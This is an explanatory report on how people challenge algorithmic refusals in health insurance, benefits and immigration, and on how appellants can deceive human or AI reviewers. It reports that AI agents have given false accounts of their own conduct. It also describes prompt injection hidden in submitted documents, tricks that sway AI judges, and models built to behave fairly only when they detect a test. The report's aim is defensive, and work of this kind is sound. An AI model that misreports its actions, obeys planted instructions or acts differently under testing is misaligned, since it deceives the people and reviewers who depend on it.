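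Internal emails from December 2022 and January 2023, which Senate investigators later obtained, come closer to the calculation above. They describe a group of UnitedHealthcare staff discussing whether machine learning could flag requests likely to end in an appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, partly by collecting better medical information at the start. That would help patients, but if the company took extra care only with cases it expected patients to appeal, it would reduce appeals and overturned decisions while leaving errors in other patients' cases uncorrected. The emails don't show that anyone built such a tool.

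HHS OIG also found that insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing care to people already living in nursing homes 40% of the time, compared with 11% for everyone else. This gap deserves investigation because nursing home residents may be less able to appeal. But they also already receive some care, so an insurer might more often judge that they don't need a higher level of it. To test whether insurers selectively refuse people who are unlikely to appeal, investigators would have to compare patients with the same medical needs but different chances of appealing.

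About half of the nursing facility requests in that study went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealthcare's parent company. It refused 14% of them. When patients appealed its refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, quotes reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs. The inspector general's figures do not show which refusals the AI influenced.

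Courts are now considering that question. A class action over naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, began in Minnesota in November 2023. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information. Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* that the judge ordered the company to produce documents about the algorithm in March 2026. The order gives the plaintiffs a chance to find proof that the algorithm caused wrongful refusals, but it doesn't settle whether it did. Ziegler describes similar suits against Humana, over its Medicare Advantage plans, and Cigna, over employers' plans.

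One of the Minnesota plaintiffs, Carol Clemens, could not eat solid food or walk without help when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing stay. According to her complaint, the insurer rejected her appeal after one day, and she fell within days of going home and suffered a severe brain bleed. The suit's best-known number, an error rate of 90%, is much weaker evidence than her medical record. It comes from the share of appealed refusals that the insurer reversed, which can be far from the error rate of all refusals, as the 2019 figures show.

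### Learning from the appeals that arrive

An insurer or agency that wants to improve its software will naturally train it on past appeals. A successful appeal marks a decision as wrong. If the developers treat every other decision as right, the software learns to treat errors that nobody appealed as correct decisions.

Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 of the refusals in each group are wrong. Half of the wronged people in the first group appeal, but only 5% of those in the second do. The reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong refusals it sees. The share of refusals that the training data mark as errors is

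measured error rate = true error rate × appeal rate of wronged people × share corrected.

This gives 4% for the first group and 0.4% for the second, although the true rate is 10% in both. The software's data includes 200 errors from the first group and 20 from the second, so it will learn to avoid wrongly refusing cases like the first group's and to keep refusing cases like the second's. If it eliminates the first group's errors, successful appeals will fall from 220 a year to 20, and the agency may conclude that the problem is nearly solved even though half of the wrong refusals remain.

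A statistician could try to correct for this by giving more weight to errors from people who rarely appeal. Dividing each group's confirmed errors by its appeal rate gives 400 for both groups (200 / 0.5 and 20 / 0.05), which correctly shows that they are equally badly served. But this requires knowing how often *wronged* people appeal, and the agency's records show only how often refused people do. If nobody in a group appeals, that group has no confirmed errors to weight. The missing information has to come from cases that nobody appealed, for example through random audits.

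Feeding appeal results back into the software can still be useful, because fixing a fault that appeals reveal also helps people who never appealed. The danger is treating the lack of an appeal as a sign that the decision was right.

### True reasons that don't help

Many refusal letters fail patients because of ordinary mistakes and omissions. Ziegler cites a federal audit that found incorrect or incomplete refusal letters at nearly half of Medicare Advantage insurers. She also cites a 2023 survey in which 35% of people on Medicare weren't sure whether they had a right to appeal, and another 7% believed they had none.

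A denial letter can also be accurate without helping the patient appeal. In one case from 2019, naviHealth's tool used the records of similar patients to predict that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. According to the patient's lawyer, the insurer refused to pay for more on day 17. If the insurer wrote that "further care is not medically necessary," it might be stating its conclusion truthfully, but the patient could argue against it far better if she knew that it matched a forecast based on other people. Ziegler reports that insurers often decline to release such forecasts because the data behind them are proprietary.

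When several explanations are true, the decision-maker can choose the one least damaging to itself. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji. The model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer can truthfully cite the experience and leave out race. Huang and Grote call this *explanation hacking*, a term they take from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

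Requiring the employer to give the main reason would not solve the problem, because race might have changed the result without being the main reason. Requiring every relevant explanation soon becomes impractical, because characteristics can matter in combination. Being white or being a man might make no difference alone, even if being a white man does. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to change, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

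In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that developers could make a biased model look fair. For models that treated groups unequally, they found simple sets of rules that gave mostly the same answers but looked fairer. A company could publish those rules as its explanation while still using the original model. The researchers called this *fairwashing*.

A year later, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues got misleading results from two of the most widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP. These tools make many altered copies of a person's data and measure how the model's answers change. Many of the copies don't resemble any real person, so the researchers trained a classifier to detect them. Their system used a discriminatory model for real people and a harmless one for the copies. One version based its decisions on race alone, yet the tools could attribute them to irrelevant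 features.

Other researchers responded with defences, including more realistic copies that are harder to detect. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that developers could manipulate counterfactual explanations too. They trained a model that appeared to offer different groups equally easy routes to approval, but gave one group a much easier route after a tiny change to that group's data. All of these were laboratory demonstrations, so they show what a dishonest developer could do but not how many have done it.

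### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides failed challenges into five kinds. His point is that most rules about algorithmic decisions address only the first.

| Failure | Example | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application and gives no reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history" but the applicant can't check it | Access to data and a chance to test the system |
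| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A mandatory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers decide as they like | Published criteria and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged | A duty to correct it |

The stages depend on one another, so fixing one may move the failure to the next. The fifth stage can occur even after a patient wins an appeal. In their letter to UnitedHealthcare, the two members of the Senate subcommittee asked how many patients had won an appeal and then been refused the same or similar care, and how soon the insurer had tried again to end coverage. If an insurer can do that repeatedly, the patient has to win every appeal to keep the care.

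To find out how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Of the 120 that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence had succeeded in 101 out of 109, and those without access had succeeded in one out of 11. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed. But six cases against platforms failed despite full access, because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what users post.

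Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap between 9% and 93%, so these figures don't show that giving people evidence raises their chances by that much. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and his tables give different counts, 11 and 13, of finished cases that lacked access. The comparison is better evidence about where lawsuits stall than about what a right to evidence would achieve in an ordinary appeal.

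### Would access to evidence help?

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that judged them. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the same version of the model. In his example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why her graduation year should matter.

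Such a test doesn't always prove that the decision was wrong. If a model gives different answers for "anxiety" and "anxiety symptoms", one of the answers is presumably mistaken, but the test doesn't show which. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Most test results would meet only the first standard.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest telling people how much equally good models disagree about them. Suppose an agency could have chosen any of 100 such models, and 30 of them would have approved the claimant. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 get her case wrong. A reviewer who knew this would have good reason to look beyond the score. If all 100 agreed, it would be better to look for false data or facts the models didn't use.

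Applicants and companies could both game testing rights. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few for someone to map what the model accepts. That may be true of one person, but an AI service acting for 1,000 rejected applicants could combine their results and learn from 50,000 queries. A company could also recognise test queries and answer them with a fairer model, much as Slack and Hilgard's system did. Stewart compares this to cheating on vehicle emissions tests. He recommends that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual queries, and that companies face penalties for treating tests differently from real applications.

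Access to evidence also does little for people who don't use it. A patient recovering from a stroke is unlikely to run 50 experiments on an insurer's software. Her doctor, a legal aid office or an AI assistant might run them for her, but selective refusal would target the patients least likely to have such help.

### Who should have to prove what?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Placing it on the decision-maker makes sense when the decision-maker holds the records and designed the system. The patient would still have to supply her medical evidence, but the insurer would have to show why that evidence doesn't justify the care. If the insurer couldn't produce the relevant record, it would lose, as a platform does in a default decision.

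Medicare Advantage already has something similar. If an insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, with the patient's file and the tools it used to decide. Medicaid managed care and individual plans on the federal Marketplace have no such automatic step. In 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in Marketplace plans. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that the prospect of an outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at their own refusals.

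Automatic review can't explain everything, because it also applies to inpatient rehabilitation, where Medicare Advantage insurers reversed only 43% of the refusals that patients appealed, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. Individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%. The programmes also cover different patients and treatments. Still, automatic review has a clear advantage over most other remedies, because a patient who has filed once doesn't have to find the strength to file again.

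AI can write a plausible medical justification for almost any refusal in seconds, so a burden of proof achieves little if the insurer can meet it with a well-written argument. The reviewer should ask what the insurer knew and relied on when it decided. New medical facts might still count, but a rationale written after the appeal arrived should not count as proof that anyone considered the patient's case before refusing it.

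A heavier burden on the agency would correct more wrong refusals but also reverse more correct ones. In the earlier example with nearly free filing, 1,000 of the 10,000 appellants had been wrongly refused and 9,000 had no valid claim, so each percentage point added to the chance of reversing a correct refusal would mean 90 more people receiving money they weren't due. A heavy burden is easier to defend where a wrong refusal does lasting harm, as it can for a patient sent home too early, than where the claimant loses a small sum that the agency can repay later.

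### Keeping the record somewhere else

These remedies depend on a trustworthy record of the decision. Stewart would require organisations to keep logs for three years and would count missing records against them. But the organisation would still be keeping the evidence about itself, and an insurer that chooses what goes into an outside reviewer's file can leave things out.

AI agents have given false accounts of their own conduct, as ABC News reported in October 2026. A decision-maker that uses agents should therefore not rely on an agent's summary of what it did. Separate software that the agent can't change should record the data the agent received, its model version, its result and any action it took.

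One way to protect such a record is to compute a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The insurer would send the code to an independent body when it issued the refusal, and print a reference number on the patient's letter. If she appealed, the reviewer could recompute the code from the insurer's file and check that it matched the one sent to the independent body. That body would not need her medical details. Because the patient would have the reference number, the insurer also couldn't pretend that the decision had never been recorded.

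The record should cover the people involved as well as the software. Since 2024, federal rules have required a physician or another suitable health professional to review any Medicare Advantage refusal based on medical necessity. Ziegler doubts that this changes much, because the major insurers said they already did it. The lawsuits allege that staff risked losing their jobs if they departed from the algorithm's results. A reviewer's signature can't reveal that pressure, but a log showing that the reviewer spent 20 seconds on each file, or agreed with the software 998 times out of 1,000, would at least give an investigator a reason to ask questions.

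An outside record can prove that nobody has changed a file since the decision, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. If the insurer's data wrongly stated that a patient could climb stairs, the record would preserve the mistake, and someone would still have to compare the file with the patient. But the same archive would also contain the refusals that nobody appealed, and an outside body could reopen some of those without waiting for a complaint.

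## How can appellants deceive a human or AI reviewer?

Appellants supply part of the record, and some of it is false. A reviewer who works from papers can see whether a bank statement looks right, but only the bank can confirm that it issued the statement. With AI, almost anyone can produce a document that looks right.

### Forged papers in immigration appeals

In October 2026 the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from first-tier immigration judges, warned that AI-generated material could pose "an existential threat" to the immigration appeal system. Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* that the tribunal had found signs of abuse in ten appeals and used its decisions in five of them to issue guidance. The appellants typically claimed to be relatives of European citizens living in Britain. The false evidence looked real and included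 bank records, proof of money transfers, residence cards, emails, and birth and death certificates.

The forgeries could be imperfect because appellants often filed them at the last minute without sending them to the Home Office, which had refused their applications and was the only party able to check the evidence. First-tier judges, unaware that the Home Office had not seen the evidence, often allowed the appeals. The Upper Tribunal also found the same email addresses in applications by people with no apparent connection, a pattern no judge could have noticed from a single file.

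A false document wasn't necessarily made by AI, and withholding evidence from the Home Office requires no technology. The warning is mainly about scale, because anyone with a chatbot and an image generator can now pull off a trick that once required a competent forger.

### Medical certificates in Brazil

A more direct example of AI forgery comes from first claims for disability benefit, where Schmitz and colleagues found AI-generated doctor's certificates. Brazil's benefits agency, INSS, lets many people claim the benefit by uploading a certificate to a service called Atestmed, without a medical examination.

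In January 2024 INSS began using software to check each certificate's signature and the doctor's name and registration number, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). The agency also compares certificates with one another. It has caught different signatures for the same doctor, as Jornal do Tocantins reports in *INSS vai permitir pedido de auxílio-doença em agência dos Correios*. INSS rejected 46% of the roughly 1.6 million requests it received through Atestmed in 2023 because they failed to meet its rules. This percentage is not a fraud rate, since some of those requests may only have been missing a detail.

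Forgers don't depend on AI either. Jornal de Brasília (2026) reports in *Atestados médicos falsos são vendidos por R$ 40 no WhatsApp e no Telegram* that sellers on the two platforms were offering false medical certificates for 40 reais in June 2026. With AI, a claimant doesn't need to find a seller and can produce a certificate that matches whatever symptoms they have described elsewhere.

### Invented citations

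False legal citations are easier to count. By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The total had been 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

New cases seem to be appearing more slowly. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he mostly credits better AI models and tools. Part of the decline may only reflect delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin is still finding old cases, and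 the counts for the most recent quarters will grow.

The count also misses every false citation that no judge wrote about. Charlotin says the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. A British collection by the barrister Matthew Lee can overcount, because it includes suspected and disputed cases. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, and 64% involved unrepresented parties, including lawyers representing themselves and companies without a representative. Lee (2026) stresses in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

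Most of these appellants and lawyers were probably not trying to deceive anybody, since the other side can quickly discover that a case is invented. In one Upper Tribunal case, a barrister had insisted that an invented case was real because ChatGPT's output had confirmed it. According to the immigration law site EIN, the tribunal held that he had acted without integrity, honesty and competence. But it accepted that he had not deliberately filed false material, because he didn't know at first that ChatGPT could make cases up.

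Forgery and error need different remedies. A warning or a better model will prevent many mistakes, but a forger will ignore the warning, use the better model and pick documents that are hard to check. So a fall in invented citations isn't evidence that forged bank statements are becoming rarer, and databases never include the forgeries that succeed.

### When polishing becomes gaming

Much of what AI does for appellants is neither forgery nor error. It makes a submission more convincing, and whether that misleads the reviewer depends on what the reviewer rewards. Computer scientists call the general problem *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. A person whose unaltered submission would be x submits x′ instead, chosen to maximise

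f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is what the reviewer's scoring rule gives for the new submission and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing the old one into it.

Suppose a reviewer scores appeal letters from 0 to 100 and allows every appeal that scores at least 60. Winning is worth $500, so f is $500 for scores of 60 or above and $0 for lower scores. Each extra point costs the appellant $20 in time and advice without AI, and $1 with it.

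| Appellant | Valid claim? | Score of own letter | Cost of reaching 60 without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 50 | $200 | $10 |
| Clara | Yes | 10 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Ben | No | 20 | $800 | $40 |

Without AI, only Ana finds it worth improving her letter, and only she wins. The rule correctly rejects Ben, but it also rejects Clara, who has a valid claim but writes badly. With AI, all three submit letters that score 60, so the reviewer can no longer use the score to tell who qualifies.

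Raising the pass mark doesn't fix this. Even a perfect 100 would cost Ben only $80, and because Clara starts below him, any mark high enough to deter him would deter her first. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is a general problem. When an institution tightens its rule to prevent gaming, qualified people also have to do more to be accepted, and the burden can fall hardest on groups that already find it harder to adapt.

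Clara's use of AI may still be honest. If the chatbot put her facts in order and cut three pages about a rude receptionist, it helped the reviewer understand her case. But if it gave Ben's weak claim a confident tone and impressive but irrelevant medical vocabulary, it made the claim harder to judge. A practical test is whether the change would still help if the reviewer checked every fact and ignored style.

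Some edits are harder to classify. Clara tells the chatbot that she can't stand for long, and it writes that she cannot stand for more than ten minutes. The new sentence is clearer and more useful to the reviewer, but if nobody ever timed her, the chatbot has invented evidence, and she may not notice. A person with a valid claim can also cheat knowingly, for example by forging a certificate for a real injury because the hospital is slow to send one.

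Some researchers, including Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in 2019, look for rules that reward real improvement over gaming. Such rules work for a student who can respond to a test by studying. Someone who disputes a past refusal can't improve the facts as they were at the time, so she can only present them better or misrepresent them.

### What sways an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer's score can depend on things unrelated to the merits of an appeal. Researchers have studied this mostly by having language models grade mathematics or answers from other chatbots, where it is easier to know which answer deserves to win. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been replaced, so the exact error rates don't carry over to an appeal in late 2026, but the kinds of error are still worth testing for.

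Writing a longer appeal is the best-documented method. Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length on a widely used benchmark where an AI judge picks the better of two answers. The same model won 22.9% of the time when asked to answer briefly and 64.3% when asked to answer in great detail. Some of that gap may be fair, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

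AI judges also favor answers that sound confident. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2025) added phrases expressing certainty or doubt to answers and found that every model they tested, including GPT-4o, changed some of its verdicts. Expressions of doubt were penalized especially heavily. An honest appellant who writes that she thinks the fall happened in March could therefore do worse than one who invents a date.

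Yerin Hwang and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, using seven techniques that included flattery, pity and appeals to authority. The mathematics stayed the same, but the models grading the solutions gave scores up to 8% higher on average. Larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion didn't eliminate the effect. An 8% rise would change the outcome only in borderline cases, but these are common in appeals.

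AI graders can accept submissions with no content. Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave them a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. GPT-4o accepted some of these as correct up to about a third of the time, and some other models did much worse. The team then trained a grader on thousands of empty answers labelled as wrong, and it accepted almost none of them. Training can evidently remove a known weakness, but this protects an agency only if it finds the weakness before appellants do.

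Human reviewers are not safer in every respect, since an appellant who relies on pity may do better with a person than with an AI. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the earlier judgment fitted precedent. The judges were influenced by the sympathetic portrayal but not by precedent, while GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern.

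An AI reviewer's weaknesses are more dangerous, though, when the same model reads every file. A phrase that works in one appeal will probably work in thousands, and anyone with access to the model can test an appeal on it before filing. Human reviewers vary in their habits, and an appellant rarely knows who will read her file.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An appellant can use *prompt injection* to deceive an AI reviewer by putting instructions to the model in the documents they submit. A language model reads the agency's instructions and the appellant's documents as one sequence of text, so it may follow instructions from either. For example, the agency may instruct the model to compare the medical evidence with the legal standard, while a sentence the appellant inserted in the medical report instructs it to do something else. If the model follows that sentence, the appellant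 controls part of the review. A human who reads the printed report may see nothing wrong, because the sentence can be written in white letters on a white page.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for any AI reading them to give a favourable review. In peer review, as in an appeal, the person who wants a good result writes the document that the reviewer reads.

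Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot (2025) tested such attacks on five AI models acting as judges in four tasks, with fifty prompts in each condition. The most successful attack worked 73.8% of the time. Smaller models were easier to fool, which matters for an agency considering one to save money.

One defence marks or transforms the text of outside documents so that the model can distinguish that text from its instructions. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, who called this *spotlighting*, reported in 2024 that it cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. However, they tested it against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, including spotlighting. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the 12 defences, but the tailored attacks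 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Even the original 2% success rate would be high if appellants could try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an appellant who submits 50 variations has a 64% chance of at least one success.

A stronger approach is to restrict what the documents can affect. In CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), one model plans the work without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the documents but can only return information, and ordinary software controls how that information can be used. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

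In an appeal, that would stop an instruction in a medical report from making the system grant the benefit, but the report could still supply a false number. The second model might return that the claimant can stand for ten minutes because a doctor wrote it, because the claimant forged it, or because a hidden instruction made the model return ten. Someone still has to look at the page and ask the doctor.

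### Asking whoever issued the document

The most direct way to test a document is to check with its source, and this works equally well whether a person or an AI forged it. Even a perfect imitation of a bank statement fails this test if the bank has no record of it. As a first step, the tribunal in the British immigration cases could, at almost no cost, refuse to rely on new evidence until it had confirmed that the Home Office had received it.

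Brazil has tried to build source checks into medical certificates. In September 2024 its Federal Council of Medicine, CFM (2024), adopted national rules for issuing and managing them and created a platform that could verify a certificate in real time. A federal court suspended the system before it became compulsory. CFM's *Nota aos médicos e à sociedade* (2024) defends the platform as an answer to growing fraud. An opinion piece in Congresso em Foco welcomes the court's decision, arguing that a compulsory system would give the council a monopoly and endanger workers' privacy. The privacy objection has some force, since a central archive of who was ill and when would be valuable to employers and thieves. An agency could avoid the need for an archive by asking the issuing clinic about a certificate, but each answer would take longer.

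Source checks fail when a real doctor signs a false statement. The medical council considers issuing a certificate without a consultation an ethical breach, but the certificate would pass any test of authenticity. Source checks also don't work when the source is hostile or gone. A tribunal could endanger an asylum seeker by asking the government she fled whether her arrest warrant is real, and a hospital may have burned down or lost its files.

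When a check fails, the agency should ask about the mismatch before refusing the appeal, because misspelled names and outdated registers will produce mismatches for honest people too. If the agency rejected every mismatch automatically, it would catch forgeries but also reject genuine documents, and the wronged claimants would have to appeal again.

### Looking up the citations

Citations are the easiest part of a filing to check, because their sources are public. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Schmitz and colleagues report that South Korea introduced a service for verifying case numbers after AI-assisted filings became a problem in its electronic courts.

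Looking up citations automatically would save judges a lot of time. A magistrate judge in New York found five invented cases in one motion and complained of having to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine procedural question. Another judge, in Texas, received a brief in which the only real citation was one the opposing side had supplied.

But a real citation can still mislead. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the Free Law Project's lookup tests whether a case exists, not whether it supports the argument. Checking that takes a careful reader, and checking whether a later court set the case aside takes another tool. Charlotin records invented and misrepresented cases separately. His entry for the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which covers two linked cases, lists four misrepresented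 authorities and one fabricated one, and an existence check would have caught only the fabricated one.

A Delaware lawyer showed how easily someone can satisfy the weaker test. After opponents complained of false quotations in a brief written with AI, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

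Using another AI to check the meaning helps, but it also makes mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real sources before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time. Newer tools may do better. It makes sense to let software find the passage and have a person read it whenever the outcome depends on it.

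The Upper Tribunal has passed some of this work to the people who file. EIN reports that the tribunal's claim form for judicial review now requires representatives to certify that each authority exists, can be found and supports the point for which they cite it. Lawyers have a reason to comply because a false certificate could harm them, but the requirement does less about self-represented appellants, who produce most of the known errors and may sincerely believe that a chatbot has checked their citations.

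The same test should apply to the decision-maker. The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use* reports that a British judge found that a Home Office asylum refusal relied on a policy document that had apparently never existed. He thought the refusal letter showed signs of AI use and compared the missing document to bogus evidence. An appellant without a lawyer would struggle to discover that an official source doesn't exist, so the tribunal's software should check both sides' references before anyone argues about them.

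### Replacing prose with factual fields

If persuasive prose distorts the review, the reviewer can ask for less of it. A form might ask how long the claimant can stand, who measured it and when. In the example above, polishing his writing would then no longer help Ben. He would have to state something false that the agency can check. How hard that is depends on how hard it is to fake a measurement, and AI helps much less with that when the agency calls the doctor. Short fields also leave little room for hidden instructions and make it easier to compare thousands of filings, as the tribunal had to do before it noticed the repeated email addresses.

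Schmitz and colleagues expect structured forms and identity checks to make flooding less likely and less severe. AI use is harder to spot in a form's short fields, but this matters only to officials who relied on odd prose to detect problems.

Forms have a serious drawback in appeals. The original decision often went wrong because the decision-maker's form had no place for the fact that mattered, and an appeal on a similar form repeats the error. A claimant may also want to argue that the agency misread the law, which she can't do by choosing from a list of symptoms. So the form needs an open section for anything it doesn't cover, and a person has to read that section. Even a short section lets a claimant report that her surgeon disagrees with the score.

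### Questioning the appellant

When the Upper Tribunal ordered appellants to attend and answer allegations of false evidence, many applied to postpone the hearing or withdraw their appeals. This suggests that the prospect of questioning deters some fraud. But an honest person without a lawyer may also be afraid to face such an allegation, so applying to postpone or withdraw doesn't prove guilt in any one case.

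Reviewers are unlikely to recognise a liar by manner. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection research found that people's average accuracy was about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Questioning is more useful for getting details that can be checked. Someone who worked in a warehouse can describe the loading bay and name a supervisor, whom the reviewer can telephone. An appellant with a forged payslip has to invent each answer on the spot and keep it consistent with documents that an AI wrote for her.

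On a video call, an appellant could read those answers from an AI on a second screen. Meeting in person prevents most of that, but requiring it can lengthen queues. In 2025 Brazil's government cut the longest disability benefit available through Atestmed, which lets people claim on documents alone, from 180 days to 30. Officials warned that this would push the queue for medical examinations to 3.6 million by the end of the year, according to O Popular's *Fila da perícia do INSS pode crescer acima do previsto*, and the government softened the change. In September 2026 it extended the documents-only rule by another 365 days, as Coimbra (2026) reports in *INSS amplia prazo de auxílio-doença sem perícia; veja o que muda*.

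ANMP (2025), the association of Brazil's federal medical examiners, told Congress that reviewing documents alone amounts in practice to presuming that private certificates are true, and asked for examinations to become the rule again. Its members carry out those examinations, so it has an interest in the outcome. It blames Atestmed for a 57% rise in INSS's backlog over two years, but that backlog includes claims for pensions and other benefits. Its criticism of the presumption is still sound, because the certificate decides the case if nobody examines the claimant or contacts the doctor.

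Questioning every appellant would overwhelm most appeal channels and be cruel to some people, such as torture survivors or those too ill to travel. It makes more sense to question appellants only when a source check has failed, the documents contradict each other, or the same phrases and addresses recur across unrelated files. An interpreter, a telephone option and a companion would help honest appellants get through the questioning.

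### Why detecting AI text doesn't settle anything

Running each submission through an AI detector would do little to help a tribunal find dishonest appeals if many honest appellants also use AI. Suppose the detector, unlike real ones, made no mistakes. Suppose also that 5% of appeals are dishonest, and that 80% of dishonest appellants and 60% of honest ones use AI to write their submissions. Among 10,000 appeals, the detector would flag 400 dishonest ones and 5,700 honest ones. A flag would raise the chance that an appeal was dishonest from 5% to only about 6.6%, and the tribunal still wouldn't know which of the 6,100 flagged appeals to investigate.

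A detector's result is even weaker evidence of an appeal's merit. Whether a claimant can stand for six hours doesn't depend on who or what wrote her letter. Federal complaints that looked AI-written were dismissed somewhat more often than others, but a judge who held that average against an individual would be punishing her because other people who used AI had weak cases. According to Rose, the Upper Tribunal took the same view in its warning, accepting that AI can be of real help to people without a lawyer and holding that suspected use is not in itself a sign of fraud.

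Detecting a synthetic *document* is different, because a hospital's scanned letter should not come from an image generator. INSS therefore has reason to check for generated images, and a positive result justifies calling the hospital. But doctors also use AI to write genuine letters, and a forger can change one figure on a real bank statement with ordinary editing software, which leaves no AI text to detect.

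## Should AI help to decide appeals?

Reviewers with a backlog don't have time to phone hospitals, read the cases behind citations or question appellants. AI could give them some of that time by doing part of the review. The risk depends on which part it does and who would notice a mistake.

| Task | A typical mistake | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting appeals into queues | An urgent case joins the slow queue | Staff, when they finally open the file |
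| Summarising the file | The summary omits the surgeon's letter | A reviewer who also reads the file |
| Recommending a result | The draft applies the wrong rule | A reviewer who works through the case herself |
| Granting an appeal | Someone who doesn't qualify gets paid | The agency, if it checks grants |
| Refusing an appeal | A wronged claimant loses again | Often only the claimant |

Each step down the table has higher stakes, but an agency can blur the distinction between steps. If a person spends only two minutes on each file that software has marked "low priority", the agency is in effect using the software to refuse most of those appeals.

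Sorting depends largely on pulling facts out of documents, which language models do well. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee decisions, compared a smaller model's answers with a stronger one's. The models disagreed about the outcome once in 555 decisions, and agreed 91% of the time on timing, the hardest question. Agreement doesn't prove that either model was right, so people also checked a sample.

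Applying the law is harder. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write out an answer, none scored above about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with an expert's answer, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. The scale favours longer answers, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. The models whose answers kept closest to the question tended to be less accurate, so a reviewer can't assume that a draft is correct because it addresses the question. Newer models that can look up the law should do better.

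Tests closer to appeals give mixed results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models averaged below 40% on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, call GPT-4o a competent judge because of how it handled the simulated war crimes appeal described earlier. But that was a single case in which the researchers supplied the facts, whereas many benefit appeals involve disputes about the facts.

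### Appeals that AI already drafts

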